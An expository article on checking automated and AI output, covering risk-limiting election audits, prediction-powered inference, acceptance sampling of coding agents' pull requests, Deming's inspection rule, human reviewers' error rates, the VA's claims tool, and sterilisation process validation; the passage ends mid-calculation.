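A fault in vote-counting software could cause it to misread thousands of paper ballots in the same way. Auditors can still check who won without finding every misread ballot, because it takes a fairly large number of them to change the result.

*A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that an audit will stop short of a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a 10% limit, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome. Like the risks in acceptance sampling, the risk limit is not the chance that a reported winner who passes the audit actually lost.

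The most economical version compares individual ballots:

1. Officials record how the machine read each ballot, and draw up a list of where all the ballots are stored.
2. They roll dice in public to produce a starting number for a random number generator, which selects the ballots.
3. People read each selected ballot and compare it with the machine's reading.
4. They stop when the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and may end up counting all of them by hand.

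In Lindeman and Stark's example, voters cast 10,000 ballots, and the machines report 4,000 votes for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up. The margin is 500 votes, or 5% of the ballots. If the reported winner did not win, the machines must have overstated the margin by at least 500 votes. Misreading one ballot can add at most two votes to the margin, which happens when a machine gives the reported winner a vote that belongs to the runner-up. The machines must then have misread at least 250 ballots, or 2.5% of the total. The chance that 96 random ballots include none of them is at most 0.975^96, or 8.8%, which is within the 10% limit.

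Lindeman and Stark's stopping rule also covers samples with discrepancies. Let m be the margin as a share of all ballots, o₁ the number of sampled ballots that overstate it by one vote, and o₂ the number that overstate it by two. Leaving aside errors that hurt the winner, which reduce the required sample, the audit can stop at a sample size of

$$n\geq\frac{4.8+1.4\,o_1+7\,o_2}{m}$$

An audit of an election with a 5% margin requires checking 96 ballots if it finds no discrepancies. A one-vote overstatement raises this to 124, and a two-vote overstatement raises it to 236. Halving the margin doubles these numbers, but the size of the electorate hardly affects them.

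Correlated machine errors do not defeat the audit, because a random draw is equally likely to pick a misread ballot whether all 250 come from one faulty scanner or from several. Auditors read the paper ballots, so a programming error in the scanner doesn't affect their readings. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, treat this "software independence" as a defining property of the method.

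Officials who hand-count whole batches have to count more ballots, because ballots from the same place tend to be similar. According to Lindeman and Stark, 100 randomly chosen ballots can be almost as informative as 100 randomly chosen precincts. For a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit in Connecticut, Fuller and colleagues cite estimates of about 1,200 ballots for individual comparison and more than 500,000 for batches. States often use batches anyway, because finding one particular ballot among millions can be slow.

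Such audits are becoming routine in the United States. After the 2026 primary, auditors in Boulder County, Colorado, compared 289 of about 100,000 ballots with the machine records and found no discrepancies (Boulder County, *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit*, 2026). Georgia checked 401 batches after its June 2026 runoff, and the hand and machine counts agreed on more than 99.99% of votes (The Citizen, *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count*, 2026). Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, joining 16 other states with similar audits (Texas Border Business, *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote*, 2026). It covers a Senate race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million votes among about 10 million ballots (Houston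 Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026). At that margin, about 40 ballots without discrepancies would be enough under Lindeman and Stark's rule.

The guarantee depends on the paper ballots being intact, because even a perfect audit proves little if someone has added, altered or removed ballots. Officials also need an accurate count of the ballots in each batch, since errors as large as the margin can invalidate the result. They normally get this count by handling every ballot, which takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states with moderate margins, according to a model by Fuller and colleagues. The researchers propose starting from rough weights or measurements and checking the machine's batch counts statistically. In their model, this makes a comparison audit in California about 438 times faster at a 3% margin.

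Human readers make mistakes too. Wyoming's 2026 audit was a hand count of 5% of ballots with no risk limit. Campbell County found ten discrepancies, all caused by the hand counters, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026).

An audit that confirms the winner may also miss a small fault. If the machines misread 0.5% of the ballots in Lindeman and Stark's example, a sample of 96 has a 62% chance of including no misread ballots. That is tolerable in an election, because 50 misread ballots can't reverse a 500-vote margin. The same risk is not tolerable in a benefits office, because each wrong decision harms a claimant however many others are correct.

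### Correcting machine labels with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference estimates a total or an average from many machine labels and a few human ones. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. Suppose a company has 100,000 chatbot answers and wants to know how many are wrong. It can have an AI model grade them all, but the grader may have a consistent bias. The method corrects for this in four steps:

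1. The machine labels every item.
2. People label a random subset.
3. An analyst averages the machine's labels over the items that people did not check.
4. The analyst works out the average difference between the human and machine labels in the subset, and adds it to the machine's average.

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, write the estimator for an average as

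$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{machine only}}\hat{Y}+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-checked}}(Y-\hat{Y})$$

Here Ŷ is the machine's label, Y is the human's, N is the number of items with only a machine label, and n is the number that people checked. If the machine makes the same mistake thousands of times and so overstates the error rate by five points, the first term is five points too high and the second is five points lower, so the bias cancels.

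Suppose people check 1,000 of the answers and find 80 wrong. The grader flagged 50 of the same 1,000, and 45 of those were wrong, so it understated the error rate in this sample by three percentage points. Among the other 99,000 answers, it flagged 4%. The corrected estimate is 4% + 3%, or 7%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. The human labels alone would give 8% with a margin of 1.7 points. People would have to check nearly 1,900 answers to get the smaller margin without the grader.

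Song and colleagues tested the method on house prices predicted from satellite images, and it gave narrower confidence intervals than the observed prices alone. But when they used the same houses both to train the prediction model and to correct its errors, the intervals were too narrow and missed the true value more often than they should. The method also requires the human-labelled items to be representative of the rest. If people label only the easy cases, both this method and a plain average of the human labels give biased estimates.

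Adding machine labels can make an estimate less precise if the machine is poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes a tuned version of the method that multiplies the machine's labels by a number λ in both terms. Setting λ to 0 ignores the machine, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a suitable λ it is never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

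Other recent work examines which items people should label and how many. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning a study and warns that researchers who treat machine labels as the truth choose samples that are too small. When the predictions are uninformative, the formulas give the same sample sizes as ordinary statistics. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) cites new work on active testing and getting the most from a fixed evaluation budget.

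Correcting the total does not correct any individual decision. In the chatbot example, the company would learn that about 6,900 of the 99,000 unchecked answers are wrong. The grader flagged 3,960 answers, of which about 3,600 are probably wrong, so roughly 3,400 wrong answers remain among the 95,000 that it passed, and the company cannot tell from the estimate which ones they are.

The three-point correction is also an average across topics. The grader could be accurate on most topics and wrong about nearly everything on one of them, and applying the same correction to each topic would make most of the results worse. A separate human sample for each suspected topic would avoid this but require more human grading. The human sample can also miss rare faults. If one answer in 1,000 contains a particular mistake that the grader can't recognise, there is a 37% chance that the human sample includes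 no example of it.

### Sampling the work of coding agents

In July 2026, tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post for software engineers, proposed applying acceptance sampling to AI coding agents. It cites a study of popular open-source projects in which 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, and other agents did most of the reviewing that took place. Teams often check whatever seems important and accept the rest if the automated tests pass, so they can't tell what share of the work they have checked or whether its quality is falling.

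In the proposal, a lot is the output of one workflow, such as a week's pull requests that update a program's components. The team sets an acceptance quality limit (AQL) for each kind of work, perhaps 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. It then looks up the sample size in the standard tables, perhaps 50 items for a lot of 500 and 125 for a lot of 3,200. If the sample contains too many defects, someone reviews the rest of the lot and audits the workflow's recent work.

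This is a clear improvement on unplanned review, and the wider audit after a rejection could uncover a common cause. However, a lot can pass despite a systematic error. For a lot of 500 and an AQL of 1%, the standard tables allow one defect in a sample of 50. If an agent makes the same mistake in ten of the 500 pull requests, the lot passes 74% of the time. In more than half of those cases, the reviewer sees the mistake once and still accepts the lot. Allowing no defects would cut the chance of passing to 35%, and investigating the cause of any defect found could lead the team to the rest.

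The post advises against mixing different workflows in one lot, and data on agents support this. In *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026), projects accepted 92% of documentation changes from OpenAI's Codex, but only 45% of all pull requests from GitHub's Copilot. *VeeReview* notes that agents' pull requests also cluster by repository (the store that holds one project's code), so separating the workflows may not be enough. A team with 20 repositories should therefore spread its sample across them instead of taking 50 changes from the busiest.

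Reviewers also need a sound way to decide what counts as a defect, and whether a project accepted a change is a poor guide. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow or inefficient code. Projects that had accepted at most 40% of agents' earlier pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had accepted more than 90% accepted 84%. A project's past acceptance rate made more difference than any measured property of the fix. A team that estimated its defect rate from rejected changes would therefore partly be measuring its own willingness to accept agents' work.

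Even a careful reviewer can approve code that fails only on rare inputs. Once live, that code runs for every user, so a single pull request that the sampling plan counted as acceptable may cause thousands of wrong results. Sampling pull requests reduces how many changes people have to read, but they still need to test each change they read on the inputs most likely to make it fail.

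## Inspecting every output

A sample can miss a rare fault because it may not include any affected cases. Full inspection, which means checking every output before or after release, removes that risk, but it is expensive because most of the outputs people check are correct. W. Edwards Deming, the critic of sampling plans, had a simple rule for deciding when full inspection is worth the expense.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

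Let k₁ be the cost of checking one item, k₂ the cost of a defect that escapes, and p the defect rate. If an inspector checks n items in a lot of N, the checks cost nk₁ and the defects among the unchecked items cost (N − n)pk₂ on average. The total is

$$\text{cost}=nk_1+(N-n)pk_2=Npk_2+n(k_1-pk_2)$$

Each extra check changes the expected cost by the same amount, k₁ − pk₂. This is negative when p is above k₁/k₂, so each check then saves money on average and the inspector should check everything. If p is below k₁/k₂, the inspector should check nothing. Checking only part of the lot is never cheaper than the better of these two options. The cost of replacing a defective item doesn't affect the choice, because somebody pays it whether the defect is found early or late.

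Suppose a check costs $4 and an escaped error costs $400. Checking every output then breaks even at an error rate of 4/400, or 1%. For 10,000 decisions, the expected costs are as follows.

| Error rate | Check none | Check half | Check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $20,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 1% | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 2% | $80,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, Deming (1989) describes a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought. A test cost 30 cents, and a bad circuit that reached the end of the line cost 100 times as much, so the break-even defect rate was again 1%. Only about 1.5 circuits in 10,000 were bad, so testing wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit. For a set with 60 circuits, the waste was $17.76, almost a tenth of the manufacturing cost.

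A bank in the same book had the opposite problem. Checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, which gives a break-even error rate of one in 2,000. About one transaction in 1,000 was wrong, so the bank should have checked every transaction.

### What the rule assumes

The rule covers one kind of part at a time and assumes that a defective part always makes the finished product fail its test, that a good part never does, and that the company tests every product before shipping it. For an office, the equivalent assumption is that every wrong decision is eventually discovered, at a cost the office can estimate. That often isn't true of benefits decisions. A claimant who never learns that a refusal was wrong bears the whole loss, and none of it appears in the office's accounts.

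Even a manufacturer can struggle to estimate k₂. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but says that damage to a company's reputation makes up most of the cost of an escaped defect. Deming agreed that nobody could estimate the business lost through unhappy customers. This guess heavily affects the result, since the break-even rate falls from 1% to 0.1% if an escaped error costs $4,000 instead of $400.

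The most important assumption is that the process is in statistical control. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, called this "a state of randomness" and stressed that manufacturing processes do not reach it naturally. People achieve it by finding and removing special causes of variation one at a time. Mood's theorem then applies, so a sample gives no reason to treat the rest of the lot differently. The rule also holds for a less stable process if all its lots are below the break-even rate or all are above it.

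In 1985, Papadakis, who supervised work on quality systems and inspection technology, tested the rule against several cases from manufacturing. He called it a critical assumption that control charts monitor the process continuously and that no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the inspector. The companies in his cases were already doing what the rule recommends, and those that inspected everything saved money by doing so. Deming had meant full inspection to last only until the process improved, but in several cases the process didn't improve, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

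### When the rate is unknown or jumps

Deming warned against checking nothing without knowing the defect rate. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter that explains the rule, adds that a buyer must still inspect enough to know that the supplier's process remains in control. If the defect rate is steady but unknown, the buyer uses a best estimate in place of p, and a sample can be worth its cost because it may move that estimate across the break-even point. Near that point, Deming preferred to check everything because that gathers information fastest.

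Deming used the term "state of chaos" for quality that varies widely and unpredictably above and below the break-even rate. For this state, he recommended rules from Joyce Orsini's 1982 doctoral thesis. Under these rules, an inspector checks everything if an escaped defect costs at least 1,000 times as much as a check, and nothing if it costs less than 10 times as much. For ratios in between, the inspector checks 200 items from each lot, releases the rest if all 200 are good, and otherwise checks the whole lot.

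The middle rule is the sampling plan (200, 0), although it comes from Deming, the best-known opponent of sampling plans. His reason was that when lots differ, a sample gives information about the rest of its lot. The saving can be large. Suppose 0.1% of an office's decisions are wrong in nine months out of ten, but in the tenth month something breaks and 10% are wrong. With the costs above and 10,000 decisions a month, checking everything costs $40,000 a month and checking nothing costs $43,600 on average. Orsini's rule costs about $14,000, because 82% of the good months pass on the sample alone and a bad month practically never does. Its drawback, as Deming noted, is that the workload becomes unpredictable.

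When an error is systematic, the average error rate can also be the wrong number to put into the rule. The program that fails on foreign income gets 1% of all claims wrong, which is the break-even rate, so checking everything and checking nothing both seem to cost $40,000. An office that knows foreign income triggers the error can apply the rule separately to claims with and without it. The office would then check the 100 claims with foreign income, for $400, and skip the other 9,900.

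### How many defects people miss

The calculations so far assume that a check finds every defect. If a checker recognises a wrong decision with probability d, full inspection still lets through a share 1 − d of the errors, and it pays only if

$$p>\frac{k_1}{d\,k_2}$$

If the checker catches only three-quarters of the errors, the break-even rate for the $4 check rises from 1% to 1.33%. If the checker also wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions, and each false alarm costs $50 to sort out, the break-even rate rises to about 1.7%. For a kind of error that the checker never recognises, d is zero and no error rate justifies the check.

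Deming thought that people verifying transactions might find only half of the errors, or two-thirds at best. If the bank's checkers found half, its break-even rate would double to one in 1,000. That is roughly the bank's error rate, so checking everything would have saved it almost nothing. Deming recommended having two people do critical work separately and letting a machine compare their results, because he thought they would rarely make the same mistake. That is reasonable for misread digits, but the comparison won't catch errors that come from both people following the same wrong rule.

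Factories have measured inspectors' accuracy for decades. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, a 2017 review by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that most inspection tasks have error rates of 20% to 30%. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks approach one error in 1,000. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms. In liquid penetrant testing, where a liquid makes surface cracks visible, recent studies found that inspectors detected only about half of the flaws.

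Choosing better inspectors is hard. One of the review's contributors ran seven studies with more than 1,000 airport security officers to find tests that predict who will spot threats in X-ray images. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the differences in accuracy. Training, clear criteria and good equipment reduce errors but don't eliminate them. The review cites a recommended limit of two hours for continuous inspection and reports that inspectors miss defects when hurried and raise false alarms when they have too much time.

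Inspection is even less reliable when defects are rare. At 60 files a day and an error rate of one in 1,000, a checker sees a wrong file about once every 17 working days. Colin Drury, writing in the review, considers human detection ineffective when defect rates are near one in a million and advises watching the process for signs of a shift instead. Automation can make the problem worse by turning an active search into passive supervision. Patrick Hall of George Washington University made the same point about reviewers of AI systems in banks, saying in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* in June 2026 that "your brain will tune out" if nothing is ever wrong.

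#### Adding more inspectors

Adding a second or third inspector helps if their misses are independent, and the size of the benefit depends on how they combine their verdicts. Suppose three inspectors each miss 25% of defects and wrongly flag 5% of good items. If the majority decides, they miss 16% of defects and flag 0.7% of good items. If an item passes only when all three approve it, they miss 1.6% of defects but flag 14% of good items.

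Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) show in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* that inspection errors flatten a sampling plan's operating characteristic curve, so the plan accepts more bad lots and rejects more good ones than intended. A majority vote among inspectors keeps the curve close to its intended shape even when they err fairly often, while requiring unanimous approval makes the plan far too strict unless errors are rare. They also warn that one badly trained inspector who checks everything can be a greater risk than several independent inspectors who check a sample.

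### People reviewing AI output

Reviewers of automated work usually see the machine's answer before they form their own. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which education experts revised deliberately wrong scores on identical student work. The researchers told some experts that a person had given the score and others that an AI had, and separately varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. They then measured how much error remained after each expert's revision. Because the work and the wrong scores were the same, a difference between the two groups could come only from the label.

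Rigissa Megalokonomou described the problem to PsyPost as AI introducing "errors that professionals aren't catching". One of the researchers said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that whether human oversight works "tends to get assumed instead of being tested". The experiment isolates the effect of the label but not the effect of errors being rare, since the scores were always wrong. An expert who has just approved several hundred correct scores may well be less alert.

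*Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports an experiment closer to office work. Its 2,784 participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and accepted or flagged each value an AI had extracted from them. Some had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, so the researchers could relate those attitudes to how people checked. The paper warns that asking people to review AI suggestions can trigger biases that make their work worse.

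In December 2021, the US Department of Veterans Affairs began using software to collect blood pressure readings and prescriptions from veterans' medical records and put them on a summary sheet for the staff who decide disability claims. The sheet included a note that the system did not check every source and that staff were still responsible for reviewing all the evidence. VA OIG's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 60 of the 183 claims completed by September 2022. Some sheets omitted readings or medication, gave wrong readings, or did not mention that a reading came from an emergency visit. Staff made inaccurate determinations on 16 of the 60 claims (27%).

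A person had decided each of those claims, so human review did not prevent the errors. But the inspectors had no similar claims decided without the sheet for comparison, and staff also make mistakes when they gather evidence themselves. The 27% therefore measures how the software and the staff performed together, and doesn't show how much the software contributed.

### The dispute over Automated Decision Support

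The department has since extended this approach to many more conditions under the name Automated Decision Support. The system searches a veteran's records for keywords and data, writes a summary, and checks whether the claim is ready for a decision or needs another medical examination first. A human rater then uses the summary to decide the claim, unlike in the separate program that grants survivors' claims by itself. The department's list of AI uses, quoted by GovExec (2026), describes a tool that "is not intended to replace trained claims processors".

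KSL published an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, into what happened as use of the tool grew. In fiscal year 2021, just before the tool launched, the department counted about 66,000 errors in gathering evidence for claims. The number rose every year and passed 329,000 in 2026. Over the same period, the share of decisions that senior reviewers sent back for more evidence or reconsideration rose from about 23% to 35%.

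The department denies that the tool causes errors. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said the department finds more errors because veterans now request four times as many of these reviews as in 2020. Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, told Congress in April 2026 that accuracy was improving. Accuracy was close to 94% on a sample of claims that included approvals and denials, the highest in two years but below the 96% target.

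Slaven's explanation could account for much of the increase. The department counts these errors only when a veteran appeals, so four times as many reviews at the old rate would have produced about 264,000 errors, accounting for three-quarters of the rise. The true share is probably smaller, because the fourfold growth in reviews starts a year earlier than the error figures. Slaven's explanation also doesn't account for why reviewers now send back a larger share of cases. The additional appeals may be stronger, claims may be more complicated, reviewers may be stricter, or the evidence may be worse.

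Devlin's figure is also inconclusive because it covers claims in general, whereas appeals come from veterans who already suspect a mistake. Accuracy could rise overall while falling among appealed cases. None of the published statistics separate the tool's errors from those of staff.

There is direct evidence that the tool makes some mistakes. In 2025, the appeals board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's treatment records in an asthma claim that the department had denied without an examination. Employees in Chicago, Puerto Rico and Louisville told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed important evidence. These reports make it hard to accept Slaven's statement that there is "no evidence" against the tool, but we can't tell from them how many of the 329,000 errors the tool caused.

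Comparing claims that went through the tool with claims that did not would also be misleading. According to a 2024 presentation on the website of SOCOM, the US special operations command, the tool handles a claim only if it meets certain requirements. For example, the service treatment records must be on file, and the department must not have denied the same condition before. Staff handle the rest, which are probably harder on average, so the tool could look better than the staff even if it were worse at the same work.

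A fair test would assign eligible claims at random to the tool or to staff. People who had seen neither the summary nor the decision would then read the complete files of a sample from each group. The department introduced the tool one condition at a time, so it could also learn something from past data by comparing error rates before and after each step. With the tool handling 50,000 decisions a month by April 2026, and a plan to apply it to 90% of claims by the end of 2027, there will soon be few comparable claims without it.

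### Automated checks on every item

Software can check a million transactions without fatigue. MindBridge's *Why Sampling Breaks in Autonomous Finance* argues that auditors should monitor all of a company's transactions because AI systems make correlated errors. If a change to a model's instructions causes it to mishandle every transaction of a certain type, a sample may not include any of them. MindBridge and the other best-known advocates of full monitoring sell software for it, so they have a financial interest in the argument.

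*Systematic and Random Errors* makes a correct point about rare faults and concedes that sampling is not mathematically obsolete. But correlated errors existed before AI, and a random sample is no more likely to miss correlated errors than the same number of scattered errors.

Full-population monitoring covers every item but tests only for the problems its designers thought of. A typical rule flags an invoice that someone has paid twice, or a payment with no matching order. Software that used Washington State's own formula would have approved every early release. But at Veterans Affairs, a simple rule flagging any survivor's decision that listed only a death certificate as evidence could have exposed the fault in the program's first week. Such a check works only if someone knows the legal requirement and writes it down.

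Some tools look for unusual transactions instead of testing fixed rules. They can find problems that nobody anticipated, but they can miss systematic errors, which are often uniform. If a program has mishandled every claim with foreign income in the same way for years, another wrong decision on such a claim will not look unusual.

Automated checks are still attractive under Deming's rule because they are cheap. If a check costs a tenth of a cent per item and an escaped error costs $400, the break-even error rate is one in 400,000. False alarms raise that rate considerably. If the software wrongly flags 1% of correct items and each review costs $4, false alarms add four cents per item and the break-even rate rises to about one in 10,000. On a million transactions of which 1,000 are wrong, software that catches 90% of the errors would raise almost 11,000 alerts, and only about one in 12 would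 be genuine. The people reviewing them would face the same boredom as any other inspector of rare defects.

### Preventing errors at their source

Shigeo Shingo, a Japanese industrial engineer who worked with Toyota, thought it better to inspect the conditions that produce defects than the finished product. In his best-known example, workers assembling a small switch sometimes forgot to insert one of its two springs. Shingo had them put two springs in a dish before assembling the switch, then take the springs from the dish. A spring left in the dish showed the worker that one was missing before the switch went any further. He called this source inspection, and he called the simple devices that make a mistake obvious or impossible *poka-yoke*, or mistake-proofing.

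Source inspection still checks every item, but it costs very little per item and doesn't rely on anyone staying alert. Baudin recommends mistake-proofing devices for parts with only a few defects per million, where inspecting samples of deliveries achieves almost nothing. In his example, a supplier has delivered three bad parts in a million, and a day's delivery of 1,000 parts has a 99.6% chance of having no defects. Checking 510 of them raises this only to 99.8%. Mistake-proofing on the production line may be less thorough than a full test, but it covers every part without extra labour or delay.

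An office can do much the same with its forms and software. Blocking child benefit forms that lacked a National Insurance number would have prevented many of the gaps in British pension records. Benefits software can send any claim with an untested combination of features, such as foreign income and a recent move, to a person for a decision. The Washington program could have stopped whenever a prisoner had both an enhancement and good time from jail, until someone had worked through such a case by hand.

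Somebody must still know what can go wrong, or at least which cases nobody has tested. The device can also be faulty. Automated Decision Support performs a kind of source inspection when it determines whether a claim needs another examination before going to a rater. If it gets this wrong for one type of claim, it will send all claims of that type forward with the same gap in the evidence.

### What review does to the savings from automation

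Organisations usually automate a task to save labour, and reviewing every output uses up some of that saving. Suppose a clerk needs 30 minutes to decide a claim, at a cost of $20, and a program does it for $1. Without review, the program saves $19 per claim. A reviewer who reads all the evidence might need 18 minutes, which costs $12. If a clerk then has to decide one claim in 20 again, that adds an average of $1 per claim, and the saving falls to $6.

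A six-minute review would cost $4 and still save $14. But in six minutes a reviewer may only have time to compare the program's decision with the program's own summary, and would then miss anything the summary left out. Veterans Affairs faces this choice with its raters. Paul Shute, its former director of benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering and understanding the evidence and then giving the veteran a decision took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending, and that the decision itself was one of the quickest parts. A tool that gathers the evidence can therefore save a lot of time, but only if raters don't have to go through the records again. In the 2023 review, VA OIG found that raters still had to do so, and that the summary sheets had not reduced this work.

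Under Deming's rule, the office in this example might not review claims at all. If 1% of claims are wrong and each error costs the office $400, errors cost $4 per claim, which is less than the thorough review and no more than the quick one. But if counting the harm to claimants raises the cost to $4,000 per error, errors cost $40 per claim without review. If the thorough review catches 90% of errors and the quick one catches half, the combined cost of review and missed errors is $16 per claim with the thorough review and $24 with the quick one, so the thorough review is the better value.

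Review uses up the smallest share of the savings when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A reviewer can confirm a blood pressure reading in seconds if the summary links to the page it came from, but can't confirm that the summary is complete without searching the whole file. An employer can also improve the conditions in which reviewers work. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes a company where the cheapest way to reach the required reliability was to give each inspector only 60 items a day. The company could hardly have found enough inspectors, or room for them, so it improved supervision and the physical working conditions instead. After a trial period, the best workload had tripled. For 10,000 claims a month, the same improvement would reduce the number of reviewers needed from about eight to three.

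## Validating the process instead of its output

Testing a vial of injectable medicine for microbes destroys it, so manufacturers can test only a sample. The usual sterility test takes 20 units from a large batch. If 1% of the vials are contaminated, all 20 will be clean 82% of the time (0.99^20). If 0.1% are contaminated, the test misses the contamination 98% of the time, according to a table from the testing laboratory Nelson Labs.

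Manufacturers have therefore shifted their effort from testing vials to validating the steriliser. They show in advance that it kills microbes reliably, then confirm that each batch went through it as planned. This makes sterilisation a proven process, one whose outputs people release with little or no checking because they have validated the process and keep it unchanged. Safety engineers and financial auditors do something similar, for somewhat different reasons.

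### How to show one in a million

USP's *Terminally Sterilized Pharmaceutical Products*, a chapter of the US pharmacopeia, allows at most one non-sterile unit in a million for medicines sterilised in their final containers. To rule out a higher rate by sampling, a manufacturer would have to test about three million units and find none contaminated. Even then, the test could miss contamination, because the culture medium may support the growth of only some microbes, according to the European Commission's *Annex 17* (2018), part of the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). BioPharm International's *Addressing limitations of sterility testing* notes that a manufacturer could test the whole batch, find nothing, and still not be certain that it was sterile.

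Validation relies on a regularity in how heat kills. The time it takes to kill nine-tenths of a microbe population at a given temperature is called the D-value. If a vial contains N₀ microbes at the start and spends t minutes at that temperature, the expected number of survivors is

$$N=N_0\cdot10^{-t/D}$$

With ten microbes and a D-value of one minute, seven minutes leaves 10 × 10⁻⁷ survivors per vial, or one in a million.

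Nobody can observe survival at that level, so microbiologists measure it in shortened cycles that leave enough spores to count. They put test strips or vials, each carrying about a million heat-resistant spores, into the steriliser and count the survivors after each cycle. With a D-value of one minute, a four-minute cycle leaves about 100 spores on each strip or in each vial. The formula then predicts that a 12-minute cycle will leave an average of one spore per million strips or vials. USP calls a cycle at least this strong "overkill".

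The temperature changes during a cycle, so engineers convert each moment into equivalent minutes at 121.1°C and add them up:

$$F_0=\sum 10^{(T-121.1)/10}\,\Delta t$$

A minute at 118.1°C counts as half a minute at 121.1°C. Suppose a fault keeps a 12-minute cycle at the lower temperature, so the load gets the equivalent of only six minutes. If each vial held ten microbes with a D-value of one minute, about one vial in 100,000 would be non-sterile, ten times the limit. A sterility test of 20 vials would have a 0.02% chance of detecting the problem, while the temperature record would show it immediately.

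The weak point of this inference is its assumption that microbes keep dying at the same rate far beyond the range in which anyone can count them, and that the product contains no microbes much tougher than expected. Annex 17 therefore requires manufacturers that rely on the method to measure the microbes in each batch before sterilisation and to identify any they find, since species that form spores may survive the heat.

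### Releasing a batch without testing it

With a regulator's approval, a manufacturer can skip the sterility test and release a batch on its process data alone, which the industry calls parametric release. Under Annex 17, at least two independent systems must check the sterilisation record, such as two people, or a person and a validated computer system. If the record shows that the cycle missed its limits, the manufacturer cannot use a passed sterility test to justify releasing the batch. A pass is almost no evidence that the batch is good, since a faulty batch in the example above passes the test 99.98% of the time.

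The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Parametric release* (2022), which covers veterinary products, calls for heat measurements from at least three runs with a fixed loading pattern, and for proof that microbes die even at the weakest permitted cycle. Three successful runs are convincing because a well-tested theory connects temperature to microbial survival, and because sensors confirm that every later run stays within the conditions of those three. As a random sample, they would be very weak evidence, since they rule out only a failure rate above 63% with 95% confidence.

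Regulators are stricter when the theory behind a process is weaker. Some medicines can't tolerate heat, so manufacturers sterilise the ingredients and containers separately and put them together in a clean room. This aseptic process keeps microbes out instead of killing them in the sealed vial, and USP says its risk can't be calculated in the same way. The EU doesn't allow parametric release for medicines made this way.

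For veterinary medicines, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2091* (2025) states that manufacturers should not be able to rely solely on end testing to demonstrate sterility. The rules have applied since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

### When the law requires validation

Medical device makers have the same problem with sterilisation, and with processes such as sealing pouches, where testing the seal breaks it. Clause 7.5.6 of ISO 13485, the international quality standard for devices, requires manufacturers to validate any production process whose output "cannot be or is not verified" afterwards, meaning that any defects would appear only in use. The previous US regulation required validation where later inspection and testing could not fully verify the results. Its replacement, in force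 since 2 February 2026, incorporates ISO 13485 by reference (ifeed, 2026).

The words "is not" cover a manufacturer that could check its output but chooses not to. The rule binds only device makers, but the same principle would require a benefits office to validate its automated program before it stopped reviewing the program's decisions.

Manufacturers usually validate a process in three stages:

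1. Installation qualification confirms that the equipment matches its design and that staff have installed and calibrated it correctly.
2. Operational qualification runs the equipment at the limits of its permitted settings, such as the lowest temperature and the fullest load.
3. Performance qualification runs the complete process repeatedly under normal production conditions and compares the results with limits fixed in advance.

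Monitoring continues after that, and clause 7.5.6 also requires criteria for revalidating the process. PIC/S, an association of national medicines inspectorates, has updated its recommendations on qualification and validation for the first time since 2007. The new recommendations took effect on 1 October 2026 and are nearly twice as long as the old ones, according to GMP Insiders' *PIC/S Issues PI 006-4 on Qualification and Validation, Effective 1 October 2026*.

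For benefits software, the first stage would confirm that the office is running the right version with the current payment rates. The second would test incomes just above and below each threshold, and awkward combinations such as foreign income and a recent move. The third would run real claims and compare the decisions with the ground truth. Most of the effort belongs in the second stage, because ordinary claims may never trigger a faulty rule.

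### Failures without a rate

Under IEC 61508, the safety standard for control systems, engineers calculate the probability of a random hardware failure from data on parts. Suppose a shut-off valve develops a hidden fault at a rate of one per million hours, and technicians test and repair it once a year. A fault that appears during the year stays hidden for half a year on average, so the probability that the valve won't close when needed is roughly

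$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}=\frac{10^{-6}\times8{,}760}{2}\approx0.0044$$

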